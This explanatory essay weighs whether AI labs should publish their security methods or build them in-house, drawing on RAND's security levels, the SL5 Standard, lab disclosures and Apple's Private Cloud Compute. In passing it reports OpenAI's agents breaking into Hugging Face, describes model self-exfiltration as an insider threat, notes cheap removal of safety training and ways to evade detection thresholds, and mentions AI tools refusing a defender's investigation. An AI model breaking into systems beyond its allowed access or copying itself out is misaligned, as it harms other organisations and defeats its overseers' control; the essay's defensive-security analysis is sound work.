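# Should AI research organisations publish their security methods or build them in-house?

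## The question and what counts as a security method

Information security (infosec) is the work of stopping people from copying, altering or disrupting computer systems, and the information in them, without permission. AI research organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind need strong security because their models and research are valuable enough to attract criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services. A security method is any reusable piece of knowledge about protecting systems, from a broad principle down to a single setting. An organisation that works out a good method can publish it for anyone to adopt, keep it in-house, or share it only with chosen organisations and governments.

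In 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, who then worked on security at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, published a forum post urging people worried about AI to take infosec seriously. A commenter asked whether infosec is dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harmful ends, even when the work is defensive. The commenter reasoned that if this work mainly produces papers and inventions that the whole field can adopt, totalitarian governments can adopt them too, but that security workers can choose whom they help if each organisation has to do its own security engineering.

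The answer was mostly about hacking. According to the answer, knowledge of how to break into systems is dual-use, since penetration testers (people whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the holes) could use the same skills for crime. But incentives favour legal work in the United States, though less so elsewhere, and the offensive side of the field was already so big and well funded that people learning to hack in order to protect AI were not much of a concern. The one caution was about using AI systems to create hacking tools. All of this may be right, but it doesn't address the commenter's case, because a government that copies a published design for guarding its models makes itself harder to break into without hacking anyone.

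### What AI organisations protect, and from whom

Most discussions start with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) concentrated on weights because they hold the results of expensive training. By the estimates it cited, Google had spent nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that era cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's safeguards. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how his research group had stripped the safety training from the model Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

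Weights are bulky, and an organisation can keep them in a few guarded places, but ideas are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Organisations also have to watch the models themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the organisation's systems as a kind of insider threat. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Afterwards, OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*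 (2026).

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from amateurs to the world's best-funded spy agencies. It then defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, for the security an organisation needs against each class. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | A measure that enters at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers firing at random | Multifactor authentication |
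| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and off local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | More than one person must approve sensitive access to weights |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, of which they can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
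| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

RAND cautiously defines the top level, SL5, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's best effort.

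Even so, the levels have become the field's common measure of security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer reach security roughly in line with SL4 once its models can automate AI research. Practice has lagged behind this recommendation. In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In its 2025 report on ASL-3, one of its tiers of safeguards, Anthropic said that state programmes specifically targeting the company were outside the scope of its defences. The SL5 Task Force, a joint effort by security specialists and AI lab staff, reports in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier organisations does not reach SL5.

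### Kinds of security method

People use "security method" for things of very different grain, and the argument about publishing changes with the grain. AI labs supply an example of each kind:

- A principle is a general rule of design. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access that its task requires. In OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the company describes applying this rule to the research jobs on its training supercomputers.
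- A standard is an agreed list of requirements that an auditor can check. Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security.
- A design is an arrangement of parts that produces some protective effect. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains egress bandwidth controls, which cap the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold the weights. To take illustrative figures, two terabytes of weights leaving at 10 megabits a second would need more than 18 days, which gives the defenders time to notice.
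- A tool is software that does some of the protecting. OpenAI built a service named AccessManager that sends each request for access to the right approvers and lets permissions for sensitive resources expire.
- A configuration is a choice of settings. Anthropic uses binary allowlisting on its staff's devices, which means that they run only programs on an approved list.
- A detection rule specifies which pattern should raise an alarm. At Anthropic, unusual use of outbound bandwidth counts as a sign that someone may be stealing weights, and security systems can then block the traffic.
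- Attack knowledge is knowledge of how to break into systems, including flaws that nobody has fixed and the tools that exploit them. It belongs on the list because defenders need it to find holes before anyone else does. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos found such flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as the careers organisation behind 80,000 Hours' *AI security* recounts.

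The categories overlap. Anthropic's bandwidth cap is a design, but the company found that building it also improved detection, because its engineers had to learn how data was flowing out of its systems.

### Portable or bespoke, published or unpublished

Whether other organisations could use a security method is a separate question from whether they get to read about it, but each of the commenter's two scenarios combines them. In one, papers and inventions are public and easy to reuse, while in the other, an engineering job inside one company is private and hard to reuse. A method is portable if another organisation could adopt it from a written account with modest effort. It is bespoke if engineers made it to fit one organisation's systems and anyone else would have to rebuild it.

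Multi-party authorisation is both portable and published. Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* described it as a pattern for others to follow. Nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Large technology companies already used the pattern widely, and Anthropic thought even new labs without their resources could implement it. The SL5 Standard is also published, and it is portable because Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an add-on to a US government catalogue of controls that many organisations already follow.

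AccessManager is bespoke, but OpenAI published an account of it in the hope of helping other labs. The service runs in OpenAI's own set-up on Microsoft's Azure cloud and enforces OpenAI's own rules about who may approve what, so another lab would have to write its own software. The principle behind it is still portable, because permissions that expire make sense almost anywhere. Other methods fall between bespoke and portable. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Trusted VMs* introduces a design, worked out with the security firm Pattern Labs, in which data stay encrypted except inside servers whose trustworthiness can be verified. Anyone can read the design, but a lab without such servers would have to get them before using it.

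The same OpenAI document gives an example of a method that is bespoke and unpublished. OpenAI lists a set of detection measures among the "bespoke controls" that protect its weights, and adds that their details are "intentionally withheld". Anthropic likewise described only some of the more than 100 controls it had added for ASL-3, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the others would be useful to them.

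The remaining methods are portable but unpublished, and they matter a lot. An attacker who learns of a flaw in a popular browser can use it against everyone who runs that browser, with hardly any adaptation. According to 80,000 Hours, when Anthropic's model Mythos found such flaws, the company withheld the model and worked with a small number of partners to repair them. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes a more routine case, in which attackers sent deceptive messages to OpenAI's employees and the company shared what it had learned of their techniques with other AI labs. In both cases, the organisation shared knowledge of attacks with a limited group. Some lab may well have a portable defence that it has shown to nobody, but there would be little public trace of it.

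The commenter's inference therefore needs qualifying. Engineers whose work is bespoke keep considerable control over who benefits from it, even if their employer writes about it. If the work is portable, they keep that control only until their employer or someone it has confided in discloses the work, which is useful to know before taking a job.

### Three worries about dual-use

People who call information security dual-use may have any of three worries in mind. The two sides in the 2022 exchange had different ones, so they did not address the question they were debating.

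There is good evidence that published attack knowledge can help attackers. Metasploit and Cobalt Strike are toolkits for penetration testers, and RAND notes that attackers, including people with very little expertise, constantly use them to probe systems for a wide variety of known flaws. Flaws remain dangerous even after a fix is released, because many victims never install it. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware were still getting into computers through flaws that others had identified from 2010 to 2012. The answer to the commenter was about attack knowledge, and its caution about AI and hacking tools carries more weight since Mythos than it did in 2022.

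Another worry is that attackers can defeat a defence more easily once they have read about it, and the likely victim is the organisation that published it. A thief who knows exactly how much outbound traffic sets off the alarm can stay just below that amount and take the data out slowly. RAND's SL4 measures include designating which details of an organisation's weight security system are sensitive, and OpenAI's silence about its detection measures is consistent with the same reasoning.

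The commenter worried about a third harm, that a published defence would work exactly as its inventors intended and help a reckless company or a repressive government protect its models and secrets. Precautions against the other two harms do little to prevent this one. Coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, does not address it, and withholding an alarm's threshold barely helps as long as the design around the alarm is public.

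A single document can raise some of these worries much more than others. Anthropic's account of its bandwidth controls describes no way into anybody's systems, so it gives attackers next to nothing to attack with. A would-be thief can learn from it that Anthropic monitors the volume of outbound traffic, but not where the limit is. Anthropic hoped its full report would help others in the AI industry who were trying to set up similar protections, but a hostile state's laboratory can read it just as easily.

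## The case for publishing

People who want AI organisations to publish their security methods point out that these organisations face similar threats and use some of the same software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the data centres that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value in one place, and lists capable states and skilled insiders among the threats to the whole class. OpenAI runs some of its riskier research jobs inside gVisor, a program that adds a barrier between a job and the machine it runs on, and Anthropic uses gVisor for its chatbot at Claude.ai. What one company learns from problems with gVisor would probably be useful to the other.

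Weaknesses overlap as well, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*, which covers a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Gladstone's researchers visited a large US technology company's data centre with former special forces soldiers and concluded that every top AI data centre was open to sabotage and theft. They wrote that one attack would cost as little as $20,000 and could shut a $2 billion site for six months to a year. They also heard of one case in which attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading company's AI data centre. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the researchers relied partly on private conversations and removed the details of the $20,000 attack from the public version.

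A theft from one AI organisation can harm all the others. Companies don't usually mind much when a competitor gets hacked, but a stolen model could end up with people who strip out its safeguards and use it to attack anybody. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the SL5 Task Force's leader, cites the spread of unsafe models to hostile states and other malicious actors as a main reason for the Task Force's work. If three labs have models of about equal strength, a spy agency needs to rob only one of them, and it will presumably pick the easiest. The lab with the best security therefore has a selfish reason to help the other two. This reason is weaker if one lab is far ahead, because only that lab has the model most worth stealing.

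Publishing is supposed to help small safety groups and universities most, since they can't afford their own security teams. This claim rests more on common sense than on figures, but the amount of work involved gives it some support. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, which RAND thinks an organisation could put in place within 6 to 12 months. A university group with no security engineer could not have written that list, and would still struggle to carry it out. Publication therefore saves such a group only part of the work, and ready-made tools help it more than documents do.

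Outside readers also find mistakes. Anthropic has released the code of its Sandbox Runtime, a program that confines AI agents to chosen files and websites. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the program failed to enforce its network limits when the user's policy listed no permitted sites. Someone who meant to block all traffic might therefore have blocked none. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub reported the bug, and Anthropic fixed it. One bug report can't show how often outside readers find mistakes, and plenty of published code has no careful readers.

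The last premise is that outsiders can check only what they can see. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the labs' safety practices, points out that a company can't just choose to demonstrate its security level, so its competitors will reasonably worry that it is cutting corners. The Financial Times has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A regulator or a job applicant shouldn't have to depend on leaks for such basic information. However, publishing a method does not prove that anyone follows it, and most of what labs have released so far doesn't provide that proof.

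### The SL5 Standard

The most ambitious attempt at a shared method is the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released as a preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. Its six authors were members of the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 and worked within the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. They drew on a technical track of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators, while a group of industry security leaders advised on direction. The SL5 Standard acknowledges OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, but states that being listed does not imply endorsement.

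Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard is meant to ensure that, by 2028 or 2029, any frontier lab could put SL5 security in place within six months of deciding to. It therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. It is designed to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with up to $1 billion, several years to work and expertise well ahead of anything public.

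The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills some of them for one kind of organisation and adds guidance. Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST's wording above their own additions, so a team that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 would change. The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, which are subject headings such as access control or personnel security. The list is partial because SL5 would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

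Control SC-7(10) shows how much an overlay can add. Under NIST's version, an organisation must prevent information from leaking out and test its defences at whatever frequency it chooses. Thiergart and colleagues turn this into a bandwidth cap of the kind Anthropic uses, and require hardware to enforce it. The weights sit in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network inside a single facility. The cap applies at the enclave's boundary and still holds if a thief has got past every other defence unnoticed.

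A lab could calculate its cap on outgoing data by dividing the size of the model by the time a theft should take. For example, a one-terabyte model and a delay of one year would give a cap of about 250 kilobits a second, enough for roughly 8,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes a token. A lab that needs more capacity can delete the model's reasoning from each response before sending it, or move data-heavy programs into the enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The control works only if the model is much bigger than the outputs the lab needs, and it may make training across several sites infeasible. Specific limits have not yet been settled.

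NIST's control SC-29 requires diverse technologies in certain components but does not specify which. Thiergart and colleagues specify network encryptors, the devices that scramble traffic between a lab's buildings. They require all such traffic to pass through two encryptors in a row, from different manufacturers. A spy agency that knows a secret flaw in one manufacturer's device can remove that layer of encryption, but it still has to break the other.

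Another control, AC-3(2), requires two people to approve sensitive actions. Labs already use this idea, but the overlay also requires that, for any operation on the weights, at least one of the two come from the most heavily vetted of five tiers of staff. A lab can enforce two-person approval by splitting a cryptographic secret between them, so that neither can act alone.

In several places the authors reach the limit of what a private company can do and point to the government:

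- Staff fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, but an employer can check it only against sources that the law lets private companies use. Adequate vetting may take classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers.
- The NSA certifies a stronger class of encryptor than the one in the standard, and only the government and its contractors can get it.
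- The most sensitive rooms follow US intelligence agencies' building rules, but the lab's own security chief certifies them. The authors leave open whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance.
- A government programme for trusted chip suppliers could help with some components, but companies without government contracts can't use it.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a larger role for the state, with a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. Publishing the standard makes it available to any lab that wants it, but doesn't give those labs a government's powers.

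There is little evidence of adoption. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a research training programme, describes the team as building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with unnamed frontier labs. In July, NIST (2026) issued an agenda that listed Thiergart as presenting the overlay at a government workshop on data-centre security. Neither activity commits a lab to adopting the standard. Anthropic, whose staff helped with the standard, wrote in May 2026 that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks, one of the standard's central features, were feasible within the next one to two years. It still planned to complete the first phase of its own research, which includes a mock secure research environment.

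Other published methods are less demanding or narrower in scope. RAND's SL3 standard also adapts SP 800-53, but it is meant to defend against organised criminals and insiders. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers an SL5 design for facilities that only run finished models. The design relies on data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and RAND believes that developers could build it today with proven technology. Because it limits connectivity, keeps software fixed and restricts physical access, RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

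NIST published a plan for AI overlays on SP 800-53 in August 2025, seven months before the SL5 Standard appeared. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) then compared the threats to AI data centres with existing protections, and NIST accepted public comments on the draft until late September.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have released

OpenAI described its research infrastructure in 2024 but published no code with the description. Besides the access rules and the AccessManager service, it explained how it controls network traffic. Research jobs can't contact the outside world by default, and staff list the permitted destinations one by one. OpenAI keeps the list short by using private links to cloud services, so fewer connections cross the internet. Any change to the code that sets up the infrastructure needs approval from more than one person, and automated checks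 compare the actual settings with the expected ones, usually several times a day.

Another lab's engineers could use these ideas to build something similar, but they would not learn which destinations are on the list or how OpenAI detects intruders. OpenAI also reported that a leading security consultancy had tried to break into the research environment, but it did not name the consultancy or give the results. In a summary of its safety work, OpenAI (2025) called the material "high-level details", which seems accurate.

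Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap that gives security goals with target dates, including centralised records of all its critical AI development by January 2027. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behaviour by people or by other models. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers about its current defences. Full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can read the full text.

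The Sandbox Runtime is different because anyone can run it. The user chooses which directories and network addresses a program may reach, and the runtime blocks the rest. Anthropic says a sandbox needs both limits because an AI agent with free access to the network could send out the user's secret keys, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. According to *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, a third-party guide, the code has a permissive open-source licence and about 4,100 stars on GitHub. Stars are a rough sign of interest and don't show how many organisations rely on the code.

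In May 2026 Anthropic followed this with an account of how it confines its models across three products. The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed it in *How we contain Claude across products*. He had often complained that it is hard to know how far to trust a sandbox without detailed documentation. The account also described risks that Anthropic had missed, including a way of getting data out through one of its own web services.

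The two companies have been most open about the outer parts of their systems. Anthropic, for example, gives away the code for its Sandbox Runtime, which protects a customer's computer from an agent, but has published only incomplete descriptions of the defences around its own model weights. That is understandable, but it means that the methods other labs most need are the hardest to copy directly.

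### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has gone further than either lab in letting strangers check its work. Private Cloud Compute is the set of servers that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises that it can't read the data people send there, and it has built a way for outsiders to test the promise. An Apple text quoted on the German technology site ComputerBase sets out the core of the mechanism, which works roughly like this:

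1. Apple computes a measurement of each release of the server software. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. It enters the measurement in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to rewrite old ones unnoticed. It also publishes the software itself.
3. Before a user's device sends any data, the server has to prove cryptographically which software it is running. If that software isn't in the log, the device refuses to send.
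4. Researchers download the release, check it against the log and look for flaws.

Apple could still write bad software under this scheme, but researchers could find a copy of any software it ran on people's data.

Apple supplies a Virtual Research Environment, which it says lets anyone install and test the server software on a recent Mac. A 2024 news report, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment*, adds that researchers can start a release in a virtual machine, modify it and debug it. Apple also pays people who report flaws. According to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, the top reward is $1 million, for showing that an attacker could run any code with any privileges. Apple has continued to update the documentation, and ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) notes an expanded security guide in July 2026 that names eight design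 principles.

Apple released source code, the form that programmers write and read, for selected components only. Researchers get the rest as finished programs, which are much harder to understand. They also test the software on their own Macs, not on Apple's servers, so they depend on the cryptographic proof to show that the servers run the same software.

Private Cloud Compute was built to protect users' data, not to stop spies from stealing a frontier model, but a lab could in principle use the same scheme to show outsiders what software protects its weights. The lab would have to publish that software and cope with research systems that change far more often than a finished product. OpenAI stresses that its researchers need to change their infrastructure quickly and sometimes need exceptions to the rules.

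### The Open Secure AI Alliance's tools

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA and other companies formed in 2026, concentrates on tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need software they can inspect, change and run themselves. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face. Commercial AI tools refused to help with the investigation because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The example supports having a capable model on hand in an emergency more than it supports publishing security designs, though NVIDIA treats the two as one cause.

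By August 2026 the Alliance had more than 120 members. Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and SpaceXAI are on NVIDIA's partner list, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Several of the tools would be useful to a small research group straight away. Hugging Face's Safetensors is a file format for weights that prevents a downloaded model from running hidden code when someone opens it. NVIDIA's Garak tests a language model for data leaks and vulnerability to malicious instructions, and its OpenShell limits what an agent can see and do. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing precise rules about who or what may access a resource. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes many more tools and introduces a draft scheme for sharing incident reports.

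The catalogue mixes finished code with work that outsiders can't yet use. Uber released only key components of a system that monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Okta was still developing its contribution, and CrowdStrike reported 96% accuracy for a model in internal tests. SpaceXAI had released a coding agent but only planned to release the weights of its Grok models. Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* sensibly calls the Alliance a new initiative and not a complete platform. Most of its tools deal with agents and software flaws. They would do little to keep a state from stealing weights, because that requires the buildings, hardware and vetted staff described in the SL5 Standard.

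### Do firms publish only what is cheap or flattering?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still reply that companies choose what to release, and pick whatever does them little harm or makes them look good. Plenty of the evidence fits that view. OpenAI's 2024 post was also a recruitment notice. Anthropic's roadmap contains dates and ambitions, but the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are public goals, not commitments. NVIDIA used the Alliance's launch to argue against blanket restrictions on open frontier AI.

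Bad news about an organisation's security tends to come out even when the organisation doesn't publish it. The SL3 estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic came from a newspaper's unnamed sources. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Attack Surface AI describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company announced the model's limited release.

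There are exceptions, some of which were damaging to admit. In August 2026 OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. It estimated that the new monitoring would need roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and said that many research jobs were still on hold until they met the new security rules. This is useful to any lab planning its own budget. But OpenAI was writing after its agents had broken into another company, when it could hardly have stayed silent. Anthropic's admissions about its sandboxes and its doubts about isolated networks are better evidence of candour, although disclosing them did it little harm.

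The objection is strongest against treating a company's account of its defences as proof that the company is secure, and much weaker against the claim that publishing helps others. A university group can block outgoing traffic by default even if OpenAI described the practice to attract recruits, and a method that was easy to release may well be easy to adopt.

Companies' own publications are likely to leave out the costly, unglamorous protections that SL4 and SL5 require. RAND and the SL5 Task Force can describe some of these because they have no product to advertise. But the Task Force learned much of what it knows from the companies' employees, so even its standard depends on what the companies let them share.

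## The case for building in-house, and how much of a method can be reused

People who want AI organisations to keep security work in-house think that a good defence depends on the organisation's own machines, staff and habits, so outsiders would get little from reading about it. They also worry that an attacker can benefit from a method just by reading about it, while another lab has to rebuild it before it is useful.

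In 2022, Nova DasSarma, then Anthropic's lead systems architect, gave 80,000 Hours an example of a detection rule. If all of a company's employees are in San Francisco and someone tries to open files from Omaha, Nebraska, software should raise an alarm. A lab with staff all over the country can't use that rule, because the alarm would go off all day. And a thief who knows about the rule can route the connection through a computer in San Francisco. So someone can consistently believe that detection rules transfer badly and that publishing them is dangerous, although people disagree about how much protection keeping them secret gives.

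Security engineers are also scarce. Ladish recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that Anthropic's whole security team in 2022 was him and one colleague, both part-time. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen people. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range the company had thought necessary.

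Anyone who publishes a tool has to document it, answer strangers' bug reports and keep fixing it. DasSarma described how this works for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. When someone finds a flaw, the maintainers fix the newest version, then apply the fix to several older versions that people still depend on. She wished more projects did this but thought the incentives were missing. Two part-timers couldn't have taken on such work, but a team of fifty could spare someone for it. Maintenance is also a much weaker reason not to publish written descriptions, which need little work once written.

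Shared tools can also spread security problems. In early 2022 someone slipped malicious code into a JavaScript package that many other projects included. The code deleted everything on the hard drive of any computer it identified as Russian or Belarusian. A lab that writes its own tools avoids some of these risks, but it can't write everything itself, and fewer people will look for mistakes in its private code.

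Finally, security can be a commercial advantage. In a 2025 document for governments considering a partnership, OpenAI promised to control access tightly and to directly approve every person or organisation that received it. A company that has spent heavily on such controls may not want to give them to a competitor for free. However, customers pay for protection and don't much care whether the method is secret. Apple, for example, makes privacy promises about Private Cloud Compute and publishes much of the software behind them. The advantage may also disappear at the highest security level, SL5. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would leave any company that paid for it behind its less careful competitors.

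### DasSarma's account of security at Anthropic

In 2022 Anthropic was a year or two old, and DasSarma was responsible for its security and its computing clusters. When asked what might persuade an attacker to choose another target, she recommended giving employees computers of the same kind, controlled by the company. If everyone has a centrally managed MacBook with an encrypted disk, a flaw in a Windows firewall does no damage. Employees who open a malicious file on their own laptops may lose their own data, but the attacker still has to find a way into the company's machines.

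She also recommended checking identity at every step. Many companies used to have a trusted network, and anyone who got onto it could open shared files without proving who they were. Under the newer approach, being on the network is not enough, and each request is checked separately. Anthropic had an unusual reason to work this way. It started during the pandemic with remote staff, so it had no shared office network to trust.

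This partly supports the in-house view, because the company's habits shaped its defences. But Google developed the idea, under the name BeyondCorp, and DasSarma was recommending it to organisations in general. Managed devices are also well known outside Anthropic.

Her account of sealed facilities gives the in-house view better support. US government agencies and their contractors do some of their most sensitive work in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility). The building has a metal shield that blocks radio signals, guards stand outside, and staff can't bring in their own devices or take code home. Software developers normally depend on online documentation and public collections of ready-made code. In a SCIF they need copies of these inside the building, and someone has to check the copies for vulnerabilities. The building rules are easy enough to share, but every lab uses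 different software and would have to do the copying and checking itself.

DasSarma thought a full SCIF was impractical for a company that serves customers online. She suggested partial versions, such as developing in rooms with no windows a camera could see through and connecting a server room to the outside only by optical fibre. A small gatekeeper program could check everything that passed between the secure systems and the outside. Ideally, engineers would prove mathematically that this program contained no errors, a technique that works best on small programs. She would not have been surprised if Anthropic eventually had to restrict remote work. Anthropic's recent doubts about isolated networks suggest that the inconvenience she described is still a serious obstacle.

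### Publishing the previous version

Outside her job, DasSarma ran Fletcher, a moderation bot for groups on the chat service Discord. It alerted a human moderator when a conversation seemed likely to get out of hand. The original version looked for strongly emotional language, especially negative language, using a word list she had carefully compiled. Moderators told her what else they looked for, and she turned their answers into rules. She could then use records of which conversations had got out of hand to train classifiers, programs that sort text into categories.

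She wouldn't describe the version in use, because users might learn to get around it. But whenever she had a better model, she released the old one, so other moderators got something that had worked in practice while troublemakers in her own groups faced a version they hadn't seen.

An AI lab could try the same thing with its detection rules. It would need to replace them often and make each new set different enough that studying the old one didn't help much. A Discord troll will probably give up after a few attempts, but a spy agency could spend months practising against the old rules. The approach also doesn't suit buildings or hardware, which a lab can't replace every few months.

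### What the labs withhold, and why

The laboratories' more recent statements only partly support the in-house view. In 2024 OpenAI called the protection of model weights "a bespoke security problem". It concluded that any compliance framework would need some customisation, but it was considering combining existing standards with custom controls rather than starting from scratch. The only details it openly refused to give were about detection, where the in-house argument is strongest.

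Anthropic gave different reasons for leaving things out. It would not specify which weapons threats it had prioritised when designing its safeguards against misuse because it feared making attempts more likely, not because of any concern about theft. It described many security measures only briefly, partly to save space and partly because security professionals would already know them.

The unpublished part of a lab's security isn't necessarily special to that lab. Anthropic surely has secrets it would rather not list, but its report also describes a great deal of borrowing. The company used NIST's catalogue of controls and a public framework for secure software development. It used another public framework, SLSA, to check where its software came from and whether anyone had tampered with it. A shorter Anthropic statement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, lists two-party authorisation and the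 approved-program list among the practices the company took from other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic regards the cap on outgoing data as more specific to protecting weights.

A lab that builds in-house still depends on other people's published work. If every organisation had kept its methods private, Anthropic would have had to invent much more in 2025. A single lab can keep its own work secret and still read everyone else's, but this works less well for all of them as more labs do it.

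### Two-person approval as a test of portability

The argument for building in-house mainly assumes that security does not transfer from one organisation to another. Two-person approval for access to model weights is a good test case, because several organisations have described this control and both OpenAI and Anthropic use it.

In Anthropic's version, a coworker approves each request, access soon expires, and employees must prove their identity with a physical security key. An attacker who takes over one employee's account still needs a coworker's approval, and the security team has fewer periods of access to monitor.

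Another lab could learn all of this in a few minutes. Putting it into practice would involve a good deal more:

| Part of the control | What a written account provides | What the other lab has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Nobody gets access alone, and permission expires | Which actions count as access to weights |
| Proof of identity | Use physical keys, which anyone can buy | How to connect the keys to its own accounts and storage |
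| The second person | Someone approves each request as it comes in | Who knows enough to refuse, and who is available at night |
| Automated jobs | Very little | How programs may read the weights when no employee is asking |
| Exceptions | A warning that they exist | Which to allow, and how to get rid of the rest |

Even finding all the weights can be hard, because a lab saves many copies during training. Two-person approval on the main store doesn't protect a forgotten copy on another server. DasSarma advised encrypting old copies and moving them to slow storage, where retrieval takes hours and an unannounced attempt can set off an alarm. Other labs can reuse this advice, but each has to find its own forgotten copies.

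The control also has to suit the way people work. If researchers at a lab make 300 requests a day to access the weights, the approvers will soon click "yes" without reading, and two-person control will be only as secure as one-person control. To fix this, the lab must change its research tools so that people rarely need to touch the weights directly, and no outsider could write those changes in advance.

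Software is harder to reuse than the rule it enforces. OpenAI built GPT-4 into its AccessManager service because staff who can't find the exact permission they need may ask for a much broader one. The model suggests narrower permissions, and people check its suggestions. A lab that copied only the rule would not get these suggestions.

Anthropic also requires partners that run its models on their own systems to put equivalent controls in place, including access approval and code review by more than one person. This implies that security methods have some use outside the company that built them. But these partners have a contract with Anthropic and can presumably ask it questions, unlike someone who only reads a published report.

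Labs also have work to do after they install a control. In 2025, Anthropic said its next steps included reducing both the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them. It had not said what the exceptions were, but a list would have been of little use to another lab, because each lab accumulates its own exceptions as researchers ask for things that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

How much can be reused would vary with the method. A lab can buy software that allows only approved programs to run, but it has to compile the list of programs itself. A cap on outgoing data needs a detailed map of the lab's own traffic. Detection rules are probably the least portable, since they depend on what is normal in one place. Reuse also depends on how similar the systems are. DasSarma's machines at Anthropic were all the same, while those at Hofvarpnir Studios, a non-profit she co-founded to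 supply computing power to safety researchers, differed in almost every way. Two frontier labs with the same kind of cloud software could exchange methods far more easily than either could with a university group.

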